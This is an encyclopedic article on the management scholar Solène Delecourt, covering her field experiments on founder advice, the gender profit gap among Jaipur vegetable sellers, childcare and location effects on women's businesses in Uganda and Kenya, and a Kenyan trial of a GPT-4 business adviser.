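# Solène Delecourt: career and research on small-business inequality and generative AI

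## Career at Stanford and Berkeley Haas

Solène Delecourt is a management scholar at the Haas School of Business, the business school of the University of California, Berkeley. She studies why profits differ so much among small firms, especially why women's firms earn less than men's. According to VoxDev's *Solène Delecourt*, she also studies how to reduce that inequality. Many of the firms in her studies are microenterprises, very small businesses that often have one owner and few or no employees, and she has collected data on them in India, Uganda and Kenya. More recently, she has studied who benefits from generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request.

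According to ExpertFile's *Solène Delecourt*, Delecourt earned bachelor's degrees in economics and law at the University of Nancy II and in economics and political science at Sciences Po in Paris, then a master's in economics and public policy from Sciences Po and École Polytechnique. She moved to the Stanford Graduate School of Business for a doctorate in business administration. She told Bleizeffer (2024), in *2024 Best 40-Under-40 MBA Professors*, that she had not known business school professor was a possible career until she got there. She finished her doctorate in 2020 (Stanford University, *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*) and joined Haas the same year.

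Delecourt's dissertation committee members study organizations. Jesper Sørensen is a professor of organizational behavior at Stanford and, according to Coursalytics' *Jesper Sørensen*, has a doctorate in sociology. JP Ferguson, now at McGill University, works on careers, labor markets and segregation, according to INFORMS, a publisher of management journals. Aruna Ranganathan studies work and inequality. According to ExpertFile, she taught at Stanford from 2015 and since 2021 has taught at Haas, where she and Delecourt are now colleagues.

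"Economist" therefore describes Delecourt only loosely. Her earlier degrees are in economics, the main outcome she studies is profit, and she uses the randomized experiments that development economists use. A Harvard fund for research in development economics also made two grants, of $28,735 and $10,610, to her and Odyssia Ng, then a doctoral student in Stanford's economics department. But neither her doctorate nor her post is in economics. Delecourt places her work between strategy, the study of why some firms outperform others, and organizational behavior, the study of how people act in and around organizations. She belongs to two groups at Haas, Management of Organizations and Entrepreneurship and Innovation. In the interview with Bleizeffer she called herself an experimentalist, which is probably the most accurate word.

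Her home page still listed her as an assistant professor in mid-2026, but she is slow to update it and American universities usually decide on tenure about six or seven years after hiring, so the title may be out of date. She has published in *Nature* and *Management Science* and sits on the editorial board of *Organization Science*. She is also a faculty affiliate of Berkeley's Center for Effective Global Action, which supports field research in poorer countries, and of the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard. Her experiment with AI advice for Kenyan business owners won the 2024 Wharton People Analytics Competition. She teaches negotiation, and in 2024 she won the Cheit Award, the school's highest teaching honor, for teaching full-time MBA students.

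### An experiment on advice between founders

As a doctoral student, Delecourt worked on her first major experiment with Aaron Chatterji and Sharique Hasan of Duke University and Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School. Founders of young companies often ask each other for advice, but it was unclear whether the advice helped. In *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?*, Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2018) set out to measure its effect on the companies' growth and survival.

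Comparing founders who have good advisers with founders who have bad ones would not answer the question, because able founders may seek out able friends, and their companies would do better whatever the friends told them. A field experiment avoids this problem by assigning the thing being tested at random in a real setting, so that the people who receive it do not differ systematically from those who do not.

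The experiment took place at a three-day retreat in Mysore, India, in January 2016. The Indian Software Product Industry Roundtable (iSPIRT), a non-profit that supports Indian software companies, ran the retreat for founders who wanted to grow their firms. More than 500 applied, 173 attended and 100 took part in the experiment. Their companies were about three years old and had a median of nine employees and $83,000 in funding. On the second day the researchers paired the participants at random. For the rest of the retreat, each pair worked through exercises on managing people, finding growth and building a competitive advantage, and the two founders advised each other on a checklist of changes to make after returning home.

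So chance decided whose advice a founder heard. Before the retreat, every founder had answered four questions about how often he or she set shared goals with the team, reviewed employees' performance, gave them direct feedback and set clear expectations for projects. The answers ran from "never" to "daily". The researchers combined them into an index on which a high score marks an active manager and a low score a passive one. (In the journal version, Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2019), in *When does advice impact startup performance?*, relabeled the two styles "formal" and "informal".)

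The index is expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread around their average. One standard deviation on this index is roughly the difference between a founder who does these things somewhere between yearly and monthly and one who does them between monthly and weekly. Because the unit doesn't depend on currency or a particular questionnaire's scale, researchers also use it to compare effect sizes across studies that measure different things.

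Chatterji and colleagues recorded the size of each company at four points: a year before the retreat, at the retreat, ten months after it and two years after it. In simplified form, their model of growth is

$$\log(\text{employees}_{it}+1) = \gamma P_i + \gamma_{\text{post}}(P_i \times \text{After}_t) + \text{other terms}$$

where $P_i$ is the index score of founder $i$'s partner and $\text{After}_t$ equals 1 for measurements after the retreat and 0 for earlier ones. If the pairing was truly random, a partner's style should have no connection with a company's size before the two founders met, and $\gamma$ should be near zero. It was 0.03. The treatment effect, meaning the difference in outcome that the thing being tested causes, is $\gamma_{\text{post}}$, and it was 0.28. The researchers read this as a company 28% larger for each standard deviation in the partner's score, or about 2.5 extra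 people at the median firm. If partners' style made no difference, a result this large would turn up by chance less than once in a hundred trials. The estimate is still imprecise: its standard error leaves a range from roughly 8% to 48%.

After two years, 74 of the 100 companies were still operating. A partner who was one standard deviation more active also raised a company's estimated chance of survival from 75% to 85%. The assistants who checked websites and LinkedIn pages to see whether companies were still operating did not know which founder had been paired with which partner. The growth and survival results overlap, though. The growth measure counts a closed company as having zero employees, so part of the 28% effect on growth comes from survival.

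Some evidence suggests that advice about management produced the effect. Ten months after the retreat, interviewers asked the founders what they had changed. Founders used about 13% more people-management vocabulary for each standard deviation increase in how active their partner was. Other traits of the partner, such as having an MBA or having raised outside investment, had no effect of their own on growth, and controlling for them did not change the main result. The effect was also much stronger among founders whose partner worked in the same city, where they could easily have kept meeting, although that comparison rests on only ten pairs.

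The study compares advice from active managers with advice from passive managers, but it cannot show how either compares with no advice, because all 100 founders in the experiment got a partner. The 73 founders outside the experiment cannot serve as an untreated control group because iSPIRT's coaches advised them separately.

This matters because people close to the study have drawn different lessons from it. Chatterji and colleagues argue that advice can help or harm. They estimate that companies with active partners grew to about 11 employees, while companies with passive partners shrank to eight after one year and four after two, and they conclude that passive managers' advice did harm. iSPIRT's *Scaling Good Advice In India's Startup Ecosystem* says that founders with laissez-faire partners got no benefit, and succeeded or failed only on their own capabilities and resources. Both readings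 fit the comparison between the two kinds of partner. The shrinkage does not show which is right, since many startups fail within two years with or without bad advice.

### Whom the advice did not help

Founders with MBAs appear to have ignored their partners' advice, whether good or bad. Among founders without an MBA, the effect of a more active partner on company size was 0.42 on the scale of the model above. The effect was 0.52 lower for founders with MBAs, which leaves it close to zero. Founders with MBAs also ran larger companies to begin with. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that formal training substitutes for advice from peers, because people who already have a framework for managing need someone else's less and are more skeptical of it.

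The researchers draw the same conclusion, on weaker evidence, about founders who had been through an incubator or accelerator, programs that train and support young companies. In one version of the model, the effect for these founders was about half that for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect for these founders fell to nearly zero only when the researchers also accounted for pairs from the same city. By chance, 25 of these founders had active partners and 15 had passive ones. This was the only imbalance among the nine characteristics the researchers checked, and adjusting for it did not change the main result.

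Pre-registration, which means publishing the planned analysis before the outcomes are known, helps most with findings about subgroups like these. Without it, researchers can look at many outcomes and subgroups and report the ones that came out well, sometimes without noticing, and a few will look good by luck. Chatterji and colleagues mention no pre-registration. A funding proposal for the project, Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Networks and Growth in India's Startup Ecosystem*, does set out the basic design in advance: survey 150 to 200 startups, randomly vary the connections between their founders, and follow what happens. But it lists learning, strategy, hiring and formal arrangements between firms as possible outcomes, and does not single out a partner's management style for testing. This is normal for a proposal but much looser than a pre-registered plan.

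The main effect is still reasonably convincing because the pairs were random and the companies looked alike before the retreat. The results on MBAs and accelerators are less convincing. Only 23 of the 90 companies in the growth analysis had a founder with an MBA, and the researchers warn that the sample limits what they can conclude about who responds to advice and why.

They also say that extending the findings to more traditional small businesses would take further research. A funded software company with nine employees has little in common with a vegetable stall, and a founder who travels to a retreat to grow a business has chosen to listen to advice. The study did not compare men with women.

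### The gender profit gap

Delecourt took up both of those subjects in her doctoral fieldwork in Jaipur, in northern India. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When Field Research Goes Awry* (2019), she and Ng wanted to know why women entrepreneurs in India make less money than men. They suspected that the cause was the women's working hours, choice of industry or customers, and ran their own market stalls to find out.

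The gender profit gap is the difference in average profit between businesses owned by men and businesses owned by women. In data gathered before their experiments, Delecourt and Ng (2019) found in *Do buyers discriminate against female-owned businesses?* that men earned 50% more than women and had 40% more inventory. These comparisons of averages do not show whether the extra stock produced the extra earnings, or whether a woman with the same stock would have earned as much.

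Delecourt's later work tests four rival explanations for why women's businesses make less profit than men's. Women may earn less than men would from the same stock, equipment, location and hours. Customers may avoid women's stalls or press women harder for discounts. Women may run businesses with less stock, in less profitable trades or in worse locations. Childcare may also reduce profits by taking up a mother's time and attention or by tying her business to a spot near home.

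## Whether women earn less from the same business

The best evidence that women earn lower returns comes from experiments that gave business owners money. For *Are Women More Credit Constrained?* (2009), de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff gave grants to randomly chosen microenterprise owners in Sri Lanka. The grants raised men's profits substantially but had no detectable effect on women's. De Mel and colleagues had earlier estimated the average return at 5 to 6% a month, far above market interest rates, but the return for women was indistinguishable from zero. They found that none of ability, risk aversion or attitudes to business explained the gap.

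Delecourt and Ng (2019) describe a similar result from Ghana in *Does Gender Matter for Small Business Performance?* Grants did not raise profits for women with small firms, and they raised profits for women with larger firms only when given in kind rather than in cash. Men's profits rose with both types of grant.

These results are hard to dismiss because the money was given out at random. If women's businesses cannot turn extra capital into profit, giving women as much stock as men would not close the gap.

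The main reply is that many women who run a business live with a man who runs one too, and the women's capital typically went into the husband's firm. A woman's own profit then stays flat even if the money earns a good return. *Household Matters* (Bernhardt, Field and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed the experiments in Sri Lanka and Ghana and added one from India, which randomly assigned a lender's female clients in Kolkata to a standard loan contract or one with more flexible repayment. Bernhardt and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that total household income rose equally whether a man or a woman had received the capital. This does not show that the gains were equal, since an imprecise estimate can hide a difference.

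In the 2017 version of the paper, Bernhardt and colleagues also reported large increases in profit among women who ran the only business in the household. This result is the most direct evidence on returns, because these households had no other business to absorb the money. But whether a woman's husband had a business was not random, so these women may differ from the others in ways that also affect profit.

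It is also unclear why money meant for women's businesses goes to their husbands' firms. The husband's firm may be the best use of it. Alternatively, women's firms may have high returns but women may lack control over their capital, as VoxDev's *What happens when investments targeting women's microbusinesses go to men?* suggests. De Mel and colleagues found signs that Sri Lankan households allocated resources inefficiently, which fits the second explanation better.

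The rival explanation is that customers treat women sellers less favorably. Delecourt and Ng point to a study of the sports card market, where buyers made lower first and final offers to women than to men. On eBay, women received about 80 cents for every dollar that men received for the identical new product. In Jaipur, Delecourt and Ng followed 113 buyers around the vegetable markets and found that they made a purchase on 81% of their visits to men's stalls and 72% of their visits to women's. But men's stalls were bigger, so the buyers may have been responding to the stall rather than the seller.

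### Identical stalls in Jaipur

Delecourt and Ng chose vegetables because both men and women sell them, nearly all sellers buy from the same wholesale market each morning, and buyers rarely stick to one seller. The 50% gap in their survey was in daily revenue rather than profit. Men reported 3,590 rupees on average and women 2,397, although they worked similar hours. The women averaged 1.2 years of schooling, compared with 7.2 for the men, and were more likely to come from the lowest castes.

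Delecourt and Ng (2018) preregistered two experiments in *Unpacking the Gender Profit Gap* to separate the effect of the seller from that of the business. In both, they set up pairs of stalls, one run by a man and one by a woman, with the same stock, layout and opening hours. They randomly assigned the sellers to the stalls.

The snack experiment tested whether customers treat male and female sellers differently. The researchers trained 44 students and surveyors to sell biscuits, savory snacks and fruit cake from a script, at the manufacturer's printed price. The sellers could not bargain or call out to passers-by, and they earned a fixed wage, so they had no reason to try harder than the script required. This kept the business and the sellers' behavior the same, so any remaining difference in sales between men and women should come from the customers.

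In the vegetable experiment, sellers did not follow a script. The researchers recruited 272 experienced stall owners, 136 women and 136 men, from other markets and gave each of them a stocked stall for one day. A typical stall had about 40 kg of tomatoes and 20 kg of okra, peas or cucumbers. Owners set their own prices, bargained as they liked, and kept the profit in addition to a Rs 500 fee. The researchers counted the cash and weighed the vegetables before and after, so the profit figures do not rely on what owners reported. With this design, a profit gap could come from customers avoiding women, from women pricing and bargaining worse, or both, but not from women having less to sell.

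| Average per seller per day | Snacks: women | Snacks: men | Vegetables: women | Vegetables: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who approached | 12.5 | 8.9 | 47.6 | 43.8 |
| Purchases | 5.4 | 4.7 | 34.5 | 31.8 |
| Revenue (Rs) | 98 | 63 | 599 | 570 |
| Profit (Rs) | not measured | not measured | 175 | 168 |

In the vegetable experiment, the gap disappeared. Women earned Rs 7 more than men, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). That p-value implies a 95% range from women earning about Rs 25 more to men earning about Rs 10 more. Men could therefore have had a real advantage of up to about 6%, but the experiment rules out one near 50%. Men and women also charged nearly the same prices, with a difference of Rs 0.02 per kilogram for tomatoes after bargaining.

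Equal stock doesn't seem to have forced men's and women's sales to be equal. At the prices sellers charged, a typical day's stock was worth roughly Rs 800 to Rs 1,150, so the average seller of either sex had plenty left unsold.

The snack result is noisier. Women's revenue was about 50% higher than men's, but a few very successful women account for much of the difference, and it is statistically significant only after adjusting for the type of seller and the number of days worked. The result is still good evidence that customers in these markets don't avoid women.

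The vegetable stalls were in three markets. *Equalizing Business Characteristics Can Close the Gender Gap in Micro-Business Performance*, a summary on Harvard's Gender Action Portal that uses the study's later title, incorrectly places them in 13, the number of markets where the researchers surveyed sellers. The study does not appear to have been published in a journal yet. Delecourt has listed it as under revision at the *Strategic Management Journal*, but her list may be out of date, because she gave the same status to a paper on the snack experiment that *Organization Science* has since published.

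### Who approaches, who bargains and who buys

Delecourt and Ng published *Women's Approachability Premium in Sales* with Laura Doering, a management scholar at the University of Toronto. The paper examines the stages of a sale, using data from two markets.

Women attracted 41% more customers than men and sold more. Customers were also more likely to chat with women about things unrelated to the sale. About 12% of customers tried to bargain with women, compared with 6% with men. Most of that difference came from male customers, who rarely asked other men for a discount. The sellers refused every request, and there was no clear sign that customers walked away to punish women for refusing.

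The researchers think customers approach a woman more readily because they expect a warmer conversation with her. The extra small talk fits this explanation but is indirect evidence of what customers were thinking.

The advantage comes entirely from the number of people who approached. In the 2019 analysis, only 43% of customers at women's snack stalls bought something, compared with 54% at men's. A researcher who looked only at customers who had stopped at a stall would have concluded that buyers discriminate against women, as the survey of Jaipur buyers seemed to suggest. Delecourt and Ng first described the extra visitors as a burden, because women had to answer more questions for each sale, but the later paper treats them as an advantage. Both descriptions are fair, and which matters more depends on what a seller's time is worth.

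Sellers could not give discounts, but the three researchers calculate that so few customers asked for one that women would have had to cut prices by more than 100% at each request to lose their advantage. They caution that haggling is more common over goods without a printed price, such as vegetables. In the vegetable experiment, sellers could haggle freely, and women did not end up with lower prices. But women attracted only 9% more customers than men, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). An advantage as large as 41% may therefore be specific to inexperienced sellers offering an unfamiliar product.

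The researchers had also planned to cut the price of snacks sold by women for part of the day, to measure how large a discount would offset any discrimination. They dropped the plan after low prices in a pilot drew a crowd so large that the team felt unsafe.

### From one day at a stall to a business

Delecourt and Ng describe their stalls as an extreme version of a capital grant, because the owner receives a whole business that she cannot pass on to her husband. The vegetable experiment is therefore a good test of whether women can sell as profitably as men, and its result fits the household explanation of the grant experiments. It is a much weaker test of what women would do with their own capital, because each Jaipur seller had the stall for a day. The Sri Lankan researchers interviewed owners for three years, according to Gender Action Portal's *Are Women More Credit Constrained?*

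The experiment left out much of running a business. The sellers did not choose their stock, borrow to pay for it or build up a clientele. They also paid nothing for vegetables they failed to sell, which removed one of the main risks of buying more. If women stock less because they are more cautious about losses, the experiment would not detect it. The stalls were also small, taking in about Rs 600 a day, a quarter or less of what owners reported earning at their own stalls. The results are therefore little evidence of whether women or men would do better with a large stall.

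Who chose to take part is a smaller concern. About half of invited sellers agreed to take part (54% of women and 48% of men), and high earners mostly stayed away. If the men who came were unusually weak sellers, their results could hide a male advantage. But they had reported about 35% more revenue than the women who took part, so this group also had a large gap. The gap did not reappear after reweighting the results to account for who took part, although that check covers fewer than 100 sellers.

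Delecourt and Ng argue that differences in access to capital cause the gap in ordinary businesses. They point to men's larger stock and to how sellers borrowed. Among those who borrowed to buy stock, 89% of women had a single source of credit, usually family, while 77% of men had two. The researchers found little sign that women worked shorter hours, paid higher wholesale prices or chose the wrong vegetables.

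This is a plausible argument by elimination, but the experiment does not establish it, because it equalized everything at once. Their own survey also gives some reason for doubt. Men's daily revenue was Rs 1,556 higher than women's in the sample they used for this analysis, and still Rs 1,099 higher when they compared sellers with the same value of stock. So differences in stock, at least as the survey measured them, account for only about 30% of the gap. The rest could reflect errors in measuring stock, or features of the businesses that the survey missed, such as location. (Childcare and location matter more in Delecourt's later work in East Africa.)

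Misreporting could also explain some of the gap. The gap before the experiment was calculated from what sellers told surveyors, and in *Do men earn more or report earning more?*, Delecourt and Ng (2020) mention signs that men overstate their revenue and women understate it. They planned to check by counting the cash of 500 vendors, but had posted no results when they last updated the study's registration in 2021. If such misreporting is common, the gap that equal stalls closed was smaller than 50%.

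The finding also may not hold in other trades. Delecourt and Ng chose vegetables because buyers do not think of them as a man's or a woman's product, and they ruled out fruit because they found no women who owned fruit stalls. Customers may well treat women differently in trades associated with one sex. In Ghana's garment sector, for example, researchers who placed extra orders found that women could start on them right away while men had to delay other work, which suggests that women had too few customers.

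Evidence from a broader set of Indian businesses supports part of the Jaipur result. Basole (2016), in *A Gender Penalty for Firm Performance in India's Informal Manufacturing Sector*, attributes 75% of the gap between men's and women's firms to differences in what he calls endowments. This finding is correlational, and women's firms still did worse than men's after he controlled for education, assets, working hours, industry and region.

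## How childcare, time and location affect women's profits

Since women in Jaipur sold as profitably as men from identical stalls, the gender profit gap may come from the conditions in which women run their own businesses. Delecourt has used surveys rather than experiments to study two of these conditions, childcare in Uganda and location in Kenya.

### Children in Ugandan drugstores

In *Childcare Matters*, Delecourt and Fitzpatrick (2021) compared women who had a small child with them at work with women in the same trade who did not. Anne Fitzpatrick, an economist then at the University of Massachusetts Boston, had collected the data in 2013 for a separate study of malaria drug quality. Her team noted whether a "small baby" (a child under two) was in the shop to help them recognize the same seller later.

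Drugstores suit the question because they sell similar products, usually have one or two workers, and serve customers who need medicine quickly and mostly choose the most convenient shop. The team found 538 drugstores in 45 mostly urban parishes and completed surveys at 452. At many shops an employee answered, so Delecourt and Fitzpatrick kept only the 154 where the owner answered and reported profits. Women owned 110 of these. The 154 shops were smaller and less profitable than the rest, since owners of larger shops often have staff do the selling.

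The study collected data from mystery shoppers and customers as well as from owners. Before the survey, pairs of mystery shoppers, who worked for the researchers and posed as customers, made 219 unannounced visits to the 110 women's shops, where they bargained and tried to buy a malaria drug. Interviewers also questioned 235 real customers as they left these shops, out of the seller's sight. The profit figures come from the owners, who reported the previous month's sales, costs and profit. If the three figures did not roughly add up, the surveyor asked the owner to clarify them.

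Men earned about 2.5 times as much as women. A small child was present in 37% of the women's shops and in none of the men's. Among women's businesses, Delecourt and Fitzpatrick estimated a 48% difference in profit between those with a small child present and those without, which they called the baby-profit gap.

| Women's shops | Child present | No child present | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit (Ugandan shillings) | 163,000 | 302,000 | 0.007 |
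| Hours worked per day | 13.4 | 13.1 | 0.81 |
| Customers on the previous day | 13.8 | 16.5 | 0.38 |
| Price mystery shoppers paid (shillings) | 7,328 | 7,145 | 0.42 |
| Visits that found no malaria drugs in stock | 13.9% | 5.7% | 0.08 |
| Owner's age | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.001 |
| Owner's years of experience | 7.0 | 10.6 | 0.02 |

The 48% figure comes from a model of the logarithm of profit that adjusts for the owner's age, experience and knowledge, the type of shop, the district and other characteristics. The researchers read the model's estimate of −0.476 directly as a percentage, a shortcut that works only for small differences. Converted properly, the estimate means that profits were about 38% lower ($e^{-0.476} \approx 0.62$), with a 95% range from roughly 4% to 60% lower. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 46%. The gap is large on any of these measures, but 110 shops are too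 few to estimate its size precisely.

### Why shops with a child might earn less

Shorter hours are unlikely to explain the difference in profits, because both groups worked about 13 hours a day, six days a week. There is also little evidence that distraction explains it. Women with a child present scored about the same on a test of memory and arithmetic, taken in conditions much like an ordinary working day. Mystery shoppers paid similar prices in both kinds of shop and were about equally likely to receive an expired drug.

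The evidence on how customers react to a child in the shop is limited. Customers of shops with and without a child present had similar incomes, traveled similar distances and gave similar reasons for their choice. Shops with a child present had 16% fewer customers, although Markus Goldstein, an economist who reviewed the study in the World Bank's *The Baby-Profit Gap for firms*, wrote that the two groups had the same number. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is so small that the data would also fit a loss of half the customers. Interviews with people leaving a shop also cannot reach anyone who saw the child and went elsewhere.

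The researchers favor running out of stock as an explanation. Restocking usually meant traveling to a wholesaler, which could take several hours and force a sole worker to close the shop. A woman with a breastfeeding child may therefore stay open with little to sell rather than make the trip. Women with a child present were more likely to say they waited until stock ran out before buying more (61% versus 46%), although this difference could be due to chance. Men's shops were out of malaria drugs on only 3.3% of visits.

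This explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages imply that women's shops had run out of stock on only 19 visits, 11 of them at shops with a child present. The difference also becomes less certain after adjusting for the characteristics of the owner and the shop (p = 0.18). More importantly, if empty shelves were the main reason for the baby-profit gap, accounting for them should shrink the gap a lot. When Delecourt and Fitzpatrick do this, the estimate moves only from −0.476 to −0.458, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Stock could matter more than this suggests, because one or two visits per shop are a crude measure of how often it runs out.

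### What else could produce the difference

The study is observational. Nobody assigned children to shops at random, and the researchers say plainly that their analysis is not causal.

Low profits could be the reason a woman has her child in the shop. Formal private childcare cost about 1.2 million shillings a month, roughly four times what the average woman without a child in her shop earned. Few owners could have paid that, but a more successful one might have hired a relative or a neighbor. Delecourt and Fitzpatrick reply that Ugandan mothers breastfeed for a median of about 20 months, so many would need to keep an infant close even if they could pay for childcare. This makes reverse causation less likely but does not rule it out, particularly for children near the age of two.

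Women with a child present were also six years younger on average and ran newer businesses, but the gap remains after the model adjusts for these differences. The model cannot adjust for factors the survey did not cover, such as the husband's income, the number of children, or whether a grandmother lived nearby. The survey also did not establish that the owner was the child's mother. The researchers calculated that unmeasured differences would barely change their estimate if they were related to the child's presence about as strongly as the measured ones. But family circumstances are probably more strongly related to who brings a child to work than the quiz scores and qualifications in the model are.

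It is harder to decide whether to adjust for business size. Shops with a child present had 38% lower sales and 42% lower costs, so they were smaller businesses. If childcare kept them small, adjusting for size would hide some of the damage it did. But if women with small shops are more able to bring children to work, size is a rival explanation and the model should adjust for it. A single survey cannot show whether the childcare or the small size came first.

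I would also discount the study's claim that the presence of a child explains 47% to 57% of the difference in log profits between men and women. Women without a child in the shop still earned about half as much as men. If all women had earned as much as those without a child there, the gap in average profits would have narrowed by only about 15%, or about 20% on the log scale.

### Experiments on time and childcare

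In 2025 Delecourt published a field experiment in *Research Policy* on how relieving time constraints affects the performance of women's businesses. It probably did not grow out of the team project in Kenya that followed up on the Ugandan study. Delecourt is the experiment's only author, while the research center J-PAL lists six researchers on the Kenyan project in *Addressing the "Baby-Profit Gap"*. A page with the same title from the non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action describes the project's surveys, focus groups and plans for childcare vouchers, but does not mention the experiment.

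*Childcare, Labor Supply, and Business Development* (Bjorvatn, Ferris and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent trial in Uganda that tested childcare itself. The researchers randomly assigned 1,496 households with one child aged three to five to four groups. One group received free full-day childcare for the 2019 school year, which cost about $111 per child. Another received the same amount in cash, which the researchers labeled a business grant and sent to the mother. A third received both, and the control group received neither.

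The offer of childcare raised the share of children in full-day care from 34% to about 82%. Some three months after the school year ended, household income was 19% higher than in the control group, with a 95% range from about 1% to 38%. (In a draft of the paper, Bjorvatn, Ferris and colleagues (2022) had reported a 44% rise.)

The effect on mothers' own businesses was less clear. Their monthly revenue rose significantly in all three treated groups, by between 42,000 and 63,000 shillings, compared with average revenue of 90,000 in the control group. With childcare alone, their profits rose by an estimated 27%, but the estimate is compatible with anything from an 11% fall to a 66% rise. Mothers did not work noticeably longer hours.

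The averages combine different results for single mothers and couples. Among single mothers, about a third of the sample, childcare nearly doubled business profits, from 24,000 shillings a month to 47,000, and raised total earnings by 45%. Mothers who lived with a partner gained almost nothing, but the fathers became more likely to work for a wage, and their earnings rose by 23%. As with the capital grants in Sri Lanka and Ghana, a study of women's profits alone would have missed this gain. Bjorvatn and colleagues suggest that couples gave the freed time to the parent who could earn more from it. They had planned this comparison in advance, but the difference between the two groups of mothers is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

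The trial shows that caring for children can hold back some women's businesses, but it does not measure the baby-profit gap. The children in the trial were three to five years old, while those in the drugstores were under two and often still breastfeeding. A nursery place for a four-year-old does not help a woman who is looking after an infant in her shop. Also, only about a third of the mothers in the trial ran a business at the start, whereas every woman in the drugstore study did.

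Cash had a clearer effect on mothers' work. It raised their average business profits by 37%, and the share who were self-employed rose from 31% to about 50%. Dividing average profits by these shares gives about 78,000 shillings per self-employed mother in the control group and 67,000 in the cash group. So the cash seems to have worked mainly by bringing more women into business, rather than by making each business more profitable. It also did serious harm. Among mothers with partners, the share who reported physical violence from them rose by 8 percentage points, from 14%. Childcare alone did not have this effect.

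### Location and other early choices

The Kenyan project focused on where women set up their businesses. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that women's businesses were 51% more likely than men's to operate from home, partly because of childcare, safety and cultural expectations. Among businesses in the same industry, men earned 64% more than women, and the gap stayed about the same through the COVID-19 pandemic.

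Delecourt and Fitzpatrick examined location more closely in a working paper with Layna Lowe and Anya Marchenko, who also belong to the Kenyan project. In their representative sample of 3,077 Kenyan businesses, women earned 47% less than men. This means men earned about 89% more than women, compared with 64% more within industries. If the two figures describe similar businesses, part of the overall gap comes from women working in less profitable industries.

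Businesses farther from the owner's home earned higher profits, and women tended to work close to home. Women also faced more competition. In a census of all firms in the area, men were more than five times as likely as women to run the only business of their kind within a given radius. A woman who sells vegetables from her doorstep, for example, may have several neighbors doing the same.

These results are also correlations. Owners who travel farther may be more ambitious, start with more money, or run types of business that would earn more anywhere. Moving a woman's stall a mile down the road might therefore raise her profits by much less than the survey suggests. She would also have to pay for transport, and perhaps for someone to watch her children.

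Only 7% of owners had changed their sector or location in the two years before the study. The researchers call such choices "sticky" and suggest that they constrain women with heavy childcare responsibilities more than men or other women. An owner who moves may lose regular customers and have to find new premises, and one who changes trade must learn the new trade and sell off her old stock. A mother who chose her location to be near her children also still has that reason to stay.

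This could explain why training, cash and advice often do less for women's businesses. Suppose 40 people a day pass one stall and 10 pass another, and training raises the share who buy from 50% to 60%. The first owner gains four sales a day and the second gains one. Similarly, cash for extra stock increases profit if the owner would otherwise have run out, but at a quiet stall the stock may sit unsold. Owners may also be unable to follow advice to move to a better location, including the AI advice that Delecourt later tested on a different sample of Kenyan owners.

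If this is right, helping owners choose a trade and a location would do more good before a business opens than after. But the 7% figure alone does not show that owners were stuck. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied, and others because a business near home suited their family best, even if it earned less. The childcare vouchers planned in Kenya could help distinguish between these explanations, since the team intends to study their effect on both women who work from home and women who do not.

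## Her studies of generative AI: who gains and who uses it

Delecourt's main study of generative AI is a field experiment that gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment on advice between founders as one reason for the setting. That experiment and a later one in Togo had found that entrepreneurs in developing countries benefit from human feedback, but researchers studying AI had almost entirely overlooked these countries. Delecourt's co-authors on the Kenyan study are Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke, David Holtz and Rembrand Koning. Koning also worked on the founder experiment.

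Cheap AI advice could narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak businesses. In earlier experiments on tasks such as writing press releases and answering customers, AI helped the weakest workers most, so struggling owners who cannot afford a consultant might also catch up. But a press release is ready to use, whereas an owner has to decide which business advice to follow and then carry it out, so AI might mostly help owners who already have good judgment. There is some reason to doubt this, because founders with MBAs appeared to gain nothing from their partners' advice in the founder experiment.

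*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*, 2026) describes an experiment in Kenya in which an AI adviser widened the gap between low and high performers, defined as those whose business results were below or above the median before the experiment. The five researchers could not detect any average effect on revenue and profit. But the adviser caused low performers to do nearly 10% worse, while high performers may have done over 15% better.

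### An adviser on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited 640 owners in 2023 through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI. After three surveys, they gave 322 of the owners, chosen at random, access to the adviser. The other 318, the control group, got links to business training guides. The owners' work included selling food and clothes, farming, and running internet cafés, and their average profit was about 19,550 Kenyan shillings a month (roughly $120).

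The adviser was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Owners reached it through WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to avoid costly or high-tech solutions and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. Owners could type a number to learn more about a suggestion. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to follow.

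The guides were meant as a placebo, because any offer of help might prompt owners to think harder about their businesses or to report better results to please the researchers. But only one of the 640 owners mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business. If owners barely used the guides, the guides could control for the offer of help but not for the benefit of sitting down to describe a problem.

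The main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit from four surveys over the following two months. Ninety-seven percent of owners completed all four. According to their online appendix, Otis and colleagues pre-registered the comparison of low and high performers on August 21, 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first of those surveys. Pre-registration makes the split result much more credible than the findings about MBAs in the founder experiment.

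### Opposite effects and an average near zero

The 2024 draft gives the estimates for each group.

| Owners | Effect on the index (standard deviations) | 95% range | Approximate change in revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | +3% to +4% |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

Because the researchers split the owners at the median, each group counts for about half of the average:

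$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.19) = 0.05$$

A study that reported only the average would have missed both the harm and the possible gain.

The raw figures in the appendix show a similar pattern. After the adviser's introduction, average monthly profit was almost the same with the adviser (25,987 shillings) as without it (25,699). But profits varied more among owners who had the adviser, with a standard deviation of 34,083 shillings compared with 27,924. Before the experiment, the standard deviations had been close, at 23,807 and 23,021.

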